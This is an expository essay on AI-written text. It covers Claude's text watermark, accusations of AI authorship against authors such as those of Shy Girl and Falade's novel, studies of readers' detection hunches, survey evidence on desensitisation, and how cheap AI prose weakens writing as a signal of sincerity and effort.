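In August 2026, several outlets reported that Anthropic would watermark text written by Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms this and gives the EU law as the reason. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it to Europe.

A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "grey" or "overcast" for a cold day. The model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

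Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each choice is between two equally likely words, and the key determines which one is used. Watermarked text matches the key every time, while other text matches half the time by luck. With five choices, the chance that other text matches on all of them is 1 in 32, which is weak evidence of a watermark. With 20 choices, it is about one in a million. If an editor then rewrites half of those 20 choices, about 15 will still match, and other text would do at least that well about one time in 50. A longer passage could still provide much stronger evidence after half its choices were rewritten.

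The watermark doesn't show whether a claim is true, and it is weaker in factual sentences. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't be added there by choosing a different word.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text may trigger Anthropic's watermark detector even if Claude only proofread or translated it. Anthropic says that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading changes so few words that there may be too little to detect. A positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

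Cable writes that Anthropic will mark more than the code requires, including exempt categories. Anthropic doesn't describe it this way in its article, but Cable's description is partly fair. The company builds the watermark into the model, so it stays active during tasks such as editing and can appear in comments in computer code, although EU guidance exempts source code.

By early December, Claude's watermark covered older models as well as new ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some older models may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. A missing watermark doesn't prove a person wrote the text, because another company's model may have written it or someone may have paraphrased it. Anthropic offers the detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and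 educational institutions, so most people who see a suspicious health post can't check it for the watermark themselves.

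## Accusations of AI authorship in bookselling and online profiles

Few readers can check a text for a watermark, and most books carry no label about AI, but some readers still accuse authors of using AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia, an independent researcher, looked for such accusations in Amazon reviews. These reviewers raised the suspicion unprompted, unlike people taking a detection test.

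Dibia collected 1,577 reviews of 78 bestsellers between 28 February and 7 March 2026. He looked for suspicion of AI authorship in the 863 reviews that gave a book one to three stars. He took the reviews that Amazon displays first and included extra one-star reviews, so they are not typical of readers' opinions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as an accusation. He told the model not to give a high score just because the book was about AI. A second model, xAI's Grok, rescored 237 of the critical reviews and gave the same score 99.2% of the time. Dibia scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's answers and disagreed about only one. Only 12 of the 50 were reviews that GPT-5.2 had not flagged, so his check provides little evidence about accusations the model may have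 missed.

The model found 38 accusations, or 4.4% of the critical reviews, but two were mistakes. One of these was a review from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, in which the reviewer only speculated that the author had not personally written the book. The table groups the results by subject.

| Subject of the book | Critical reviews | Accusations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
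| Other AI and machine learning | 230 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Computer security and programming | 215 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Gardening, American history and self-help | 381 | 11 | 2.9% |

Three self-published books received all 13 accusations in the generative AI category. One of them, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averages 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of the 18 critical reviews in the sample said or suggested that AI wrote it.

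Dibia collected the reviews only once, so they can't show whether suspicion has grown. They suggest that readers seldom mention AI, even in complaints. Research that Dibia cites found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained some AI text. Bestsellers may contain less, but many readers may also not notice AI text, or notice it and not think it worth mentioning.

### Suspicion and bad writing

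Reviewers who accused an author of using AI also complained more about the book's contents than other critical reviewers did. Their reviews scored 0.90 standard deviations higher for complaints about shallow content and 0.78 higher for complaints about poor presentation, such as repetition and bad grammar. In a random pair of one accusing review and one other critical review, the accusing review would score higher for complaints about shallow content roughly 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

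The link between suspicion of AI and complaints about the writing has several possible explanations. Bad writing may make readers suspect AI. Readers who already suspect AI may read less generously and find more faults. AI may also have written some of these books badly. Reviewers recorded their suspicion and their complaints together, after forming both, so the reviews can't show which came first. Nobody has established whether AI wrote any of the books, and Dibia makes no claim either way.

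The star ratings are just as ambiguous. Of the reviews that accused a book of being AI-written, 68% gave one star, compared with 50% of the others. Suspicion may have lowered these books' ratings by a star or two, or the worst books may have attracted both suspicion and low ratings.

Part of the difference in complaints comes from the comparison itself. The most common complaints in critical reviews were about things like misleading titles, damaged deliveries and formatting. Reviewers who suspect AI usually have a reason to discuss the prose, unlike someone whose book arrived with a torn cover. The model also scored suspicion and quality from the same few sentences, so it may have counted "this reads like ChatGPT" as a complaint about shallow content. Its scores for presentation agreed only moderately with Dibia's own (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the 0.78 figure is less reliable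 than the 0.90.

Dibia tried to make a fairer comparison by looking only at reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content. Among these, 16 of 123 reviewers of books about AI also accused the author of using AI, compared with 6 of 136 reviewers of gardening, history and self-help books. He suggests that when a book is about AI, disappointed readers can easily explain its faults by saying AI wrote it.

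The evidence that a book's subject alone makes readers suspicious is weaker than it looks. At least nine of the 16 accusations must have been against books in the generative AI category, because reviewers of the other AI books made only seven. Those nine or more all concern three self-published books, which may well contain AI text. The other AI books attracted accusations at almost the same rate as the books on gardening, history and self-help, and their rate should have been higher if the subject alone made readers suspicious.

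An experiment could test whether suspicion of AI use lowers ratings and whether bad writing causes suspicion, both of which could easily be true. Researchers could prepare a careful and a careless version of the same chapter, and tell a random half of the readers of each version that the author was rumoured to have used AI. If the rumour lowered ratings, suspicion would be partly to blame for low ratings. If, among readers who heard no rumour, those given the careless version suspected AI more often, bad writing would be causing suspicion.

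### Airbnb hosts under suspicion

*AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2019 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, tested whether suspicion of AI authorship reduced trust in Airbnb hosts. In three experiments, people who thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI-written profiles trusted hosts less if a profile was labeled as AI-written or if they suspected it was. People who thought all the profiles were written by AI did not trust hosts less than those who thought all were written by humans.

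The results for suspected profiles have the same weakness as the Amazon reviews, since an awkward profile might make a reader both distrust the host and suspect AI. The results for labelled profiles are more useful because the experimenters assigned the labels. They suggest that believing a profile is AI-written does some harm in itself.

A mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles plausibly matters because, when only some hosts use AI, a guest may wonder why this one didn't bother to write a few sentences. If every host used AI, using it wouldn't distinguish one host from another. Dibia points out that Amazon also sells a mixture of books with and without AI text, and that shoppers can't easily tell them apart. An honest author can therefore lose trust because other authors use AI.

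### *Shy Girl*

Publishers, unlike most Amazon reviewers, can stop a book from being sold. Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman forced to live as a man's pet, in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), early reviews were positive, but many readers later pointed out what they saw as signs of AI.

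In March 2026, The New York Times presented Hachette with evidence that the novel *Shy Girl* was AI-generated. A day later, Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. Hachette said it had conducted a thorough review. The Times, as quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*, said it appeared to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

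Ballard told the Times that she had not used AI to write the book. She said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it without her knowledge. She also said she couldn't explain exactly how the editing had been done because she was planning legal action.

Accounts differ on what Hachette's review found. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the Times, reports that Hachette concluded large portions of the book were AI-generated. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, refers more cautiously to what the Times "claimed was evidence".

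Ballard and her critics agree that somebody used AI on the text, so the readers who noticed something may have been right. They disagree about how much of the wording came from a model and whether Ballard knew. Readers can't settle either question from the prose. Abdulhai and colleagues found with student essays that a model editing a human draft can leave many of the same marks as a model writing from scratch, and no feature of a sentence can show whether the author or her editor pasted it into a chatbot.

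Readers had complained for months about the book's prose and lack of depth, but Hachette acted only after a newspaper got involved, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). A publishing consultant quoted in the article finds it hard to believe that nobody connected with the book at Hachette knew about the online discussion. He also thinks Hachette gave Ballard no chance to defend herself in public.

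### Jerry Falade's lost book deal

In late July 2026, Jerry Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript of his crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, before publication. Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, had sold the publishing rights to Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, in an auction with 13 other publishers. The deal was reportedly worth more than $2 million and included a second book.

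Their email to publishers, quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), said they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". This is weaker than saying that AI wrote the book. According to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, told the trade magazine The Bookseller that an editor had raised concerns during the submission process and that Falade had then given conflicting answers about his use of AI.

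Falade denied the allegations, writing "Definitely innocent!!!" on social media. Plagiarism Today reports that he told the Wall Street Journal he had used AI for research but not for writing. He also worried that someone had put his book through faulty detection software, which Gerald denied. According to *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), from the commentary site SmarterArticles, Falade said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development.

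None of this establishes who wrote the novel. If Falade's answers did change, an agent had a reason to stop vouching for him, but people can change their answers because a question is vague. Someone who asked a chatbot about police procedure might say "no" when asked whether they used AI for the book, and "yes" when asked whether they used it at all. Cable, who drafts by hand and has ChatGPT transcribe the pages, could give different answers for the same reason.

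Publishers and agents also have reasons to drop a book without proof, including the risk of a public backlash and uncertainty over copyright. The US Copyright Office said in a 2025 report that AI-generated material qualifies for protection only if a human has contributed enough of the expression, and that writing prompts is not enough. A publisher that pays $2 million for a novel wants to be sure it can stop others from copying it. "I think the honor systems unfortunately are broken," Jane Friedman, who has written a book about the industry, told KERA.

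### What drafts can prove

Another accused author, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, denies using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country* and, like Falade, points to a record of how her book came about. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, had predicted the problem in Publishers Weekly in April, when she asked how authors who haven't used AI would prove the "humanness" of their writing as accusations became more common.

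Drafts are useful evidence if honest authors are more likely to have them than those who used AI. Suppose 100 of 200 accused authors wrote their books themselves, and 90 of them can produce convincing drafts. Suppose 30 of the 100 who used AI can too, perhaps because they saved several versions as they edited the model's text. A publisher who kept only the authors with convincing drafts would keep 90 honest authors and 30 AI users, and drop 10 honest authors and 70 AI users.

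The numbers are invented, but they show who such a rule would hurt. The ten honest authors might have typed over their drafts in a single file or thrown away their notebooks. Until recently, novelists had no particular reason to keep this material. If publishers came to rely on drafts, people who use AI would also have more reason to fake them.

Detection software could provide separate evidence, since the best programs wrongly flagged almost no human-written documents in tests by Desai and colleagues. It would help least in a case like Ballard's, where the dispute is about who used AI and how much editing the AI did.

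An author's past misconduct is even weaker evidence of AI use. In October 2026, the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien denied using AI to write his award-winning bestseller *C'était ça ou mourir* but admitted to plagiarising in the past, according to The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026). The admission gives people a reason to doubt his denial, but it doesn't show how he wrote this novel.

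### Judging by feel

Many accusations start with an impression that the reader can't fully explain. In *It's Giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) studied these impressions with 76 participants. They call this a "felt sense", a hunch that comes before the reader can put it into words.

The texts were abstracts of research papers. Undergraduates had written some of them for papers published in a journal before generative AI was widely used, and ChatGPT or Google's Gemini had rewritten others. Fifteen university teachers, staff and graduate students met in groups of two or three and received one abstract by a student, one by an AI and one by both. They discussed which was which, and researchers then interviewed them separately. The other participants read two abstracts online and explained their decisions in a survey.

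Velasquez and Teston studied people's reasons and did not set out to measure accuracy. They found that particular features of a text prompted a hunch, which readers then supported with their own experience and knowledge. One online participant mentioned the "language pattern" and added, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off."

A hunch like this may be right. One of the best experts in Russell and colleagues' study relied on how an article flowed rather than on a list of words. But an accused author can't disprove a reader's feeling that the prose is slightly off. If the reader objected to a particular fact or phrase, the author could explain where it came from.

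Readers may also react differently to the same text. Dibia cites research in which professional copy-editors judged whether texts were "slop", a common insult for careless AI content. Their agreement ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The editors were judging quality, not authorship, but reviewers often treat the two as the same.

Some of Velasquez and Teston's participants became uncomfortable when they explained their hunches aloud. They heard themselves assign some qualities to people and others to machines, and began to question the values behind this. For example, a lecturer who says a paragraph is too well organised for a student may realise how that would sound to the student who wrote it. Velasquez and Teston think such moments could make readers more aware of how they judge, but they did not test whether the discomfort leads to fairer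 decisions. Most participants also taught writing or literature, and all of them knew AI might have written the texts.

### What the Amazon reviewers cited

The Amazon reviewers were not always specific either. Dibia had two models sort 36 of the accusations by the main evidence that the reviewer gave:

| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style, such as dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
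| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Bad grammar, incoherence or poor editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as strange pictures | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A style unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Only the strange pictures and doubtful authors, seven cases in all, are evidence of how the book was made. A reviewer of one gardening guide said that the author didn't exist and that the photos showed the wrong plants. A second reader can check such details much more easily than a complaint about style. Dibia found four books that several reviewers suspected of involving AI, with at least some reviewers citing this kind of evidence.

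The four complaints about grammar and editing are harder to justify, because Russell and colleagues' experts treated nearly perfect grammar as the sign of AI. Older or cheaper models that made more mistakes may have written some of the books. But if readers suspect both clean and clumsy prose, any author will find it difficult to avoid suspicion.

### Who gets accused wrongly

At least two of the Amazon accusations were certainly wrong, because they were about machine learning books published before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that most of a 2018 book was "either AI generated" or something similar, and another wrote in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if the author had copied it from ChatGPT.

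Dibia's figures for recent books can be used to estimate how often readers make false accusations. About 223 of the critical reviews concerned books from before 2023, and two (0.9%) contained an actual accusation of AI authorship. The rate for newer books was about 5%. If readers wrongly accused newer books at the same 0.9% rate, about six of the roughly 35 accusations would be false. The true number could be higher, because some reviews of the older books predate ChatGPT, when nobody would have thought to blame it.

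Authors who write to a formula may be especially likely to be accused of using AI. All six accusations in the computer security category were against study guides for CompTIA exams, which certify technical skills. These guides follow a published list of exam topics, so they are bound to be somewhat repetitive. The reviewers cited poor writing or style, or gave no evidence. Some of the guides may contain AI text, but a dull human-written guide would attract the same complaints. The untrained freelancers in Russell and colleagues' experiment similarly mistook the neutral tone of news articles for a sign of AI.

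People writing in a second language face a related risk. One reviewer of a security guide wrote that it was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". The reviewer thought the same features could come from AI or from a second-language writer, and could not tell which. Jakesch and colleagues' later experiments give some support to the concern, because readers of freelancers' profiles wrongly took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI. Readers who judge this way will make more false accusations against people who make more mistakes in English, although the experiments did not directly compare native and non-native writers.

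Falade says racial bias shaped the response to his novel, according to Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*. One case can't show whether he is right, since white authors have also faced accusations and nobody knows how an identical manuscript by someone else would have fared. Researchers could test the general claim by giving editors the same human-written chapter under names that suggest different backgrounds and asking how likely they think it is that AI wrote it. They would need a separate test for differences in style between groups of writers, using texts known to be human-written, with the names removed.

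In May 2026, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that a "100% AI generated story" appeared to have won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for the Caribbean region. *The serpent in the code* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that his claim spread quickly, before any newspaper of record had covered it. A well-known expert may be right about a story, but people who repeat the accusation add no evidence. Ten reviewers who each notice that a gardening author doesn't seem to exist provide much better evidence than ten thousand people who have read the same post.

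The damage from an accusation also depends on the author's position. Among the bestsellers in Dibia's sample, those with at least one accusation had a median sales rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the others, so they were selling at least as well. This doesn't show that accusations are harmless, because the sample excludes any book they drove off the bestseller list. But an established book with thousands of good ratings can apparently survive a few accusations in its reviews. A first-time novelist without such ratings may lose the chance to be published if one agent or publisher has doubts.

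## Whether habitual acceptance is desensitisation, and what it does to trust

Most readers of AI-written text move on from the email or news summary without accusing anybody of using AI. A common worry, which may be true of some readers, is that they have read so much machine prose that it no longer bothers them even where it should. But people can also accept AI-written text for other reasons, with quite different consequences for trust.

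### Four explanations of acceptance

Suppose a woman is pleased with a warm thank-you note that ChatGPT wrote. She may never have thought to ask who wrote it, or she may have seen plenty of AI-written notes and decided that they are good enough. She may mind a great deal but have given up checking because it is tiring and she is often wrong. She is desensitised only if she once minded and, after hundreds of such notes, no longer does, although the note still warrants a reaction.

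Each time, an observer would see her thank the sender and ask no questions. The explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Why the reader accepts the text | If exposure rises | If someone mentions that AI may have written it | If the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considered authorship | No change, unless she discovers that AI wrote something she had trusted | She thinks less of the sender | Little change, unless the stakes make her wonder |
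| Learned that AI text is good enough | She accepts more if the text serves her well, and less if it doesn't | Little change | She becomes choosier where errors or authorship matter |
| Gave up checking | She checks even less, but still minds | She feels uneasy, but doesn't check | She starts checking again |
| Became desensitised | She reacts less to text that she knows is AI-written | Little change | She still reacts weakly |

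Desensitisation is hardest to distinguish from sensible adjustment, because both can weaken a reader's reaction as exposure grows. Comparing reactions when the stakes are low and when they are high should help to separate them. A reader who has adjusted will accept an AI-written dishwasher manual but may still object to an AI-written condolence letter, while a desensitised reader will accept both. Even then, calling the second reader desensitised assumes that the condolence letter deserves an objection. Someone who thinks only the words matter would say that this reader has correctly learned to ignore authorship.

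So far, reminders have produced clear reactions. In Zhu and Molnar's study, readers who were reminded thought less of Alex than uninformed readers did, which suggests that the uninformed readers had not considered authorship. Such reactions are hard to reconcile with widespread desensitisation, at least towards personal messages.

There is less evidence about readers who gave up checking for AI authorship. In *Turing Fatigue*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki says that whenever he reads an email or an essay, he pictures a gauge on his forehead that swings between "R" for robot and "H" for human. Stock phrases push it toward "R", while a typo or an awkward sentence pushes it toward "H". He expects this constant judging to wear readers out, but as far as he knows, nobody has studied this effect.

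Wondering whether AI wrote each message could easily take enough time to make giving up reasonable. Someone who receives 60 emails a day and spends a minute wondering about each loses an hour. If her verdicts are little better than guesses, as most untrained readers' are, she gains almost nothing from that hour. We could test whether she still cared by adding a free and reliable detector to her email program, because a reader who had merely given up would use it and a numb one probably wouldn't. Zaki is a counterexample to numbness, since he says his gauge has become sharper over the years.

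### What repeated surveys can show

If exposure desensitised readers, people should have become more comfortable with AI-written text as they encountered more of it. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford has surveyed the public about AI every year since 2024. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) reports that in the six countries with comparable figures, daily use of tools such as ChatGPT rose from 7% to 16% and then 28%. The share of people who had used AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 38% in 2026.

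In 2026, 12% of people said they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same share that *What the public wants* gives for 2025. The share comfortable with news made entirely by people rose from 62% to 67%, although part of the rise may be due to the three countries added to the survey in 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, adds that discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion. People who judge each use of AI on its merits might well answer this way, since an opinion column is supposed to express a person's opinion.

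This is reasonable evidence against a general loss of concern, but it is incomplete, because people can keep an opinion after the feeling behind it has faded. Someone could tell a pollster every year that they dislike AI-made news and still scroll past an AI label every morning without caring.

Much of the new exposure to AI text is also the wrong kind to test for desensitisation. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of people had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, with search engines a main source, while 24% had seen a label saying that content was made with AI. Nobody expects a search summary to have a personal author, so people may get used to AI-written text there and still object to it in an apology.

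Many people seem to have decided that AI text is good enough for looking things up. Among those who use AI to answer factual questions, 75% trust the answers. Yet only 21% say they use it because it is more reliable than other sources, while 64% say they want a faster or easier answer. The trust figure is probably too high, because most people who distrust the answers will have stopped asking. Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more accepting. Simon and colleagues gave people true-or-false questions about AI and found that those who scored higher used and trusted it slightly less, once the analysis controlled for their greater awareness of it. Nakano and colleagues had found that readers with higher AI literacy were somewhat more tolerant, but those readers had rated their own literacy.

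In the United States, concern about AI has grown along with awareness of it. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). These questions cover AI in general, so indifference to AI-written prose could be growing even as concern about AI rises.

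Another Pew Research Center survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that most Americans think it is important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but few feel confident they can. Search Engine Journal's article about the survey, *Pew*, puts these shares at 76% and 12%. People who care about the difference but don't expect to be able to tell are the most likely to give up checking, though a single survey can't show whether they have.

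Desensitisation remains a guess on this evidence, because none of these results tracks individual readers over time. The 12% who were comfortable with AI-made news in 2026 may be the same sort of people as in 2025. Or half of the comfortable group may have changed their minds while an equal number of others became comfortable, leaving the total at 12%. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, but its published percentages compare everyone who answered in one year with everyone who answered in another. The label experiments described earlier also did not retest the same readers months later.

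### Better models or more trusting readers

One result does look like readers becoming less wary. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, conducted a meta-analysis of misinformation made with generative AI, combining 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people considered AI-generated text more accurate and credible in the more recent studies than in the older ones.

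But the newer studies also tested newer models. Suppose readers believe a false text when its plausibility, as they judge it, exceeds a threshold of 0.5. If the plausibility of an old model's texts is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, readers will believe about 31% of them. If a better model raises the mean to 0.5, readers will believe 50%, even though they are just as careful as before. They would also believe 50% of the old model's texts if they became less careful and lowered their threshold to 0.

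The trend alone therefore can't show whether the models or the readers changed. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) attribute it to the models, writing that false AI-generated text has become more believable as language models have grown more sophisticated. Researchers could test this by showing today's readers the texts from the older experiments. If readers have become more trusting, they should find those texts more credible than the original readers did. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because an old model's clumsy paragraph may look worse to someone used to newer models.

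The studies may differ in other ways, such as their topics and participants. They also measured whether people believed false claims, not whether they cared who wrote them, and a reader can mind that a machine wrote an article and still believe what it says.

The same meta-analysis found the opposite trend for AI-generated images and videos. People have become more sceptical of them, even though they presumably see far more of them than they used to, so exposure evidently doesn't have to make people less wary. Valenzuela and Herasimenka attribute this to public awareness and to crude fakes, such as hands with seven fingers, which show people what a fake looks like. False text seldom contains such obvious errors, so its readers don't learn in the same way, and the Prague experiment suggests how much difference immediate correction can make.

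Readers also still respond to warnings. When researchers explained beforehand how AI systems produce text and that they make mistakes, or prompted people to think about accuracy, people rated misinformation as less credible by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If readers were desensitised, these warnings should have had little effect. But the warnings were about accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers feel about authorship. Most of the research also comes from the United States and Western Europe.

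### What a thoughtful apology is worth

Readers' reasons for accepting AI-written text matter because prose is often evidence about the person who sent it. Economists call an act a costly signal if it is harder for people who lack a certain quality or motive, so that doing it is evidence of having that quality or motive. A thoughtful apology used to be a costly signal because a person who wasn't sorry had less reason to spend an evening writing one.

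Suppose that half of the people who owe an apology are sincere. Before AI, 80% of the sincere people write a thoughtful one, and so do 20% of the insincere. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sender of a thoughtful apology is sincere is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose that AI makes thoughtful apologies easy, so that 90% of the sincere and 80% of the insincere send one:

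(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The table gives the numbers for 1,000 people.

| What the recipient gets | Sincere people | Insincere people | Chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful apology, before AI | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| No thoughtful apology, before AI | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Thoughtful apology, with AI | 450 | 400 | 53% |
| No thoughtful apology, with AI | 50 | 100 | 33% |

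A reader who doesn't adjust still gives every thoughtful apology an 80% chance of being sincere, and so expects 680 out of 850 to be sincere when only 450 are. The four explanations differ on whether the reader adjusts. Someone who has never considered authorship will make this mistake without knowing it. Someone who has given up checking may still have lowered their estimate to 53%, because they can know, without examining any particular apology, that thoughtful ones have become easy to produce.

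A reader who does adjust avoids the mistake, but can hardly tell the sincere from the insincere any more. Judge Gilbert was in this position with the arsonist's letters.

Adjusting leaves this reader's average level of trust unchanged. Before AI, the reader gives half of the 1,000 people an 80% chance of being sincere and the other half a 20% chance, which averages 50%. With AI, the reader gives 850 people a 53% chance and the other 150 a 33% chance, which still averages 50%. But the reader is less able to direct trust towards the people who deserve it.

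In practice, this loss of information can still look like general distrust. A cautious reader who forgives only people at least 70% likely to be sincere would forgive 500 people before AI and nobody afterwards. For an easygoing reader who requires only 50%, the same loss would raise the number forgiven from 500 to 850, which is almost everyone.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The percentages in the apology example are invented, but something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal, similar to a cover letter.

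Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well a large sample of the proposals fitted the job advertised. The score gave most weight to signs that the applicant had read the advertisement and tailored the text to it. Near-copies of the same person's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only about 88 seconds, so a signal can be useful even if it takes little effort.

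In that period, the same worker's proposals were better tailored when they took longer to write. Hired workers whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring were also five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers behaved as if they knew this, valuing that increase as much as a price cut of $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

By spring 2024, the scores no longer predicted five-star work. For each standard deviation increase in score, the estimated change was close to zero, give or take roughly 2.4 points. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Employers now valued a one standard deviation increase in score at $14.85, 42% less than before.

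Employers had therefore adjusted, but apparently only partly, since they still favoured tailored proposals after tailoring had stopped predicting success. They may have had other reasons to like them. Applications per job had also more than doubled, from 29 to 63, so some employers may have read less carefully. Galdin and Silbert tried to count only applications that an employer had probably looked at, but an employer can look at a proposal without reading it closely.

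Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the same website around the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation also weakened for letters written without it. People who tailored their own letters lost part of their advantage because others could now produce tailored letters with a click.

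These employers had money at stake, and those who had hired before could learn from how the jobs turned out. Zhu and Molnar's participants had no money at stake and no earlier outcomes to learn from. The contrast suggests that people revise their habit of acceptance when mistakes are expensive and visible. An apology is a harder case because its recipient may never find out whether the sender meant it.

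The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the launch. Both results can be right, because the total number of hires can stay the same while the people hired change, and because real proposals still carried some information.

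### The case that distrust will spread

Robbins and Blundell (2026), in *Losing Our Voice?*, argue that people cannot escape the damage by refusing to use AI. A man who writes his own love letter cannot stop the recipient from wondering whether ChatGPT wrote it. Once readers know that any letter might be artificial, they have reason to doubt even the honest ones. Robbins and Blundell expect this distrust to lower the value of what people write, much as perfect fakes lower the price of a luxury handbag.

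They also think people will be discouraged from expressing themselves. One of the two has a partner who sometimes writes her poems, which she finds lovely and cheesy. He dislikes technology and would never use AI, but another man in his position might worry that everyone else's poems were better and have a chatbot write his. His partner would then lose the poems she wanted because of what other couples were doing. The costly-signal example supports the same conclusion, since sincere people have less reason to make an effort that readers can no longer recognise.

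Robbins and Blundell also claim that AI output isn't communication, because the system has no feelings or opinions to communicate. Their argument about distrust requires only that readers care whether a person wrote the text and can't find out, so it doesn't depend on this claim.

In 2023, Jeff Hancock told Stanford HAI that a flood of AI content could undermine people's habit of trusting by default and reduce their trust in each other. He also expected people to adapt and hoped norms and laws would help.

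The evidence from Freelancer.com supports part of this case, because letters written without the website's tool also lost value. So does Jakesch and colleagues' finding that Airbnb readers distrusted suspected AI profiles when they expected a mixture of human and AI text. Going from doubting letters to doubting people is a much bigger step. In the apology example, a reader who adjusts correctly trusts people as much on average as before. General distrust would need another cause, such as readers overreacting or treating any use of AI as a sign of bad character. The large penalties in Zhu and Molnar's experiments make that quite possible.

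Falling trust in the news is weak evidence of such a spread. The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* reports that trust in news fell significantly in 29 of the 48 countries in a 2026 survey. The researchers link the fall to political polarisation, a wider distrust of institutions and the habit of getting news from less trusted platforms. AI may have contributed, but these figures can't show how much.

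### The case that trust can move elsewhere

People have never relied on prose alone. If a written apology stops being informative, its recipient can look at what the sender does. Suppose that 60% of sincere people would also come and apologise in person, compared with 10% of insincere ones, and that among people of each kind, those who send a thoughtful letter are no more likely to visit than the rest. A visit then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 6. After an AI-era letter, the odds are 450 to 400, or 1.125, so:

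1.125 × 6 = 6.75, which is a chance of about 87%

That is better than the 80% the letter alone used to provide. The visit works because a chatbot can't make one, but it takes an afternoon and is impossible for people who live far apart. Many sincere people would not go, and the reader would have little way of recognising them as sincere.

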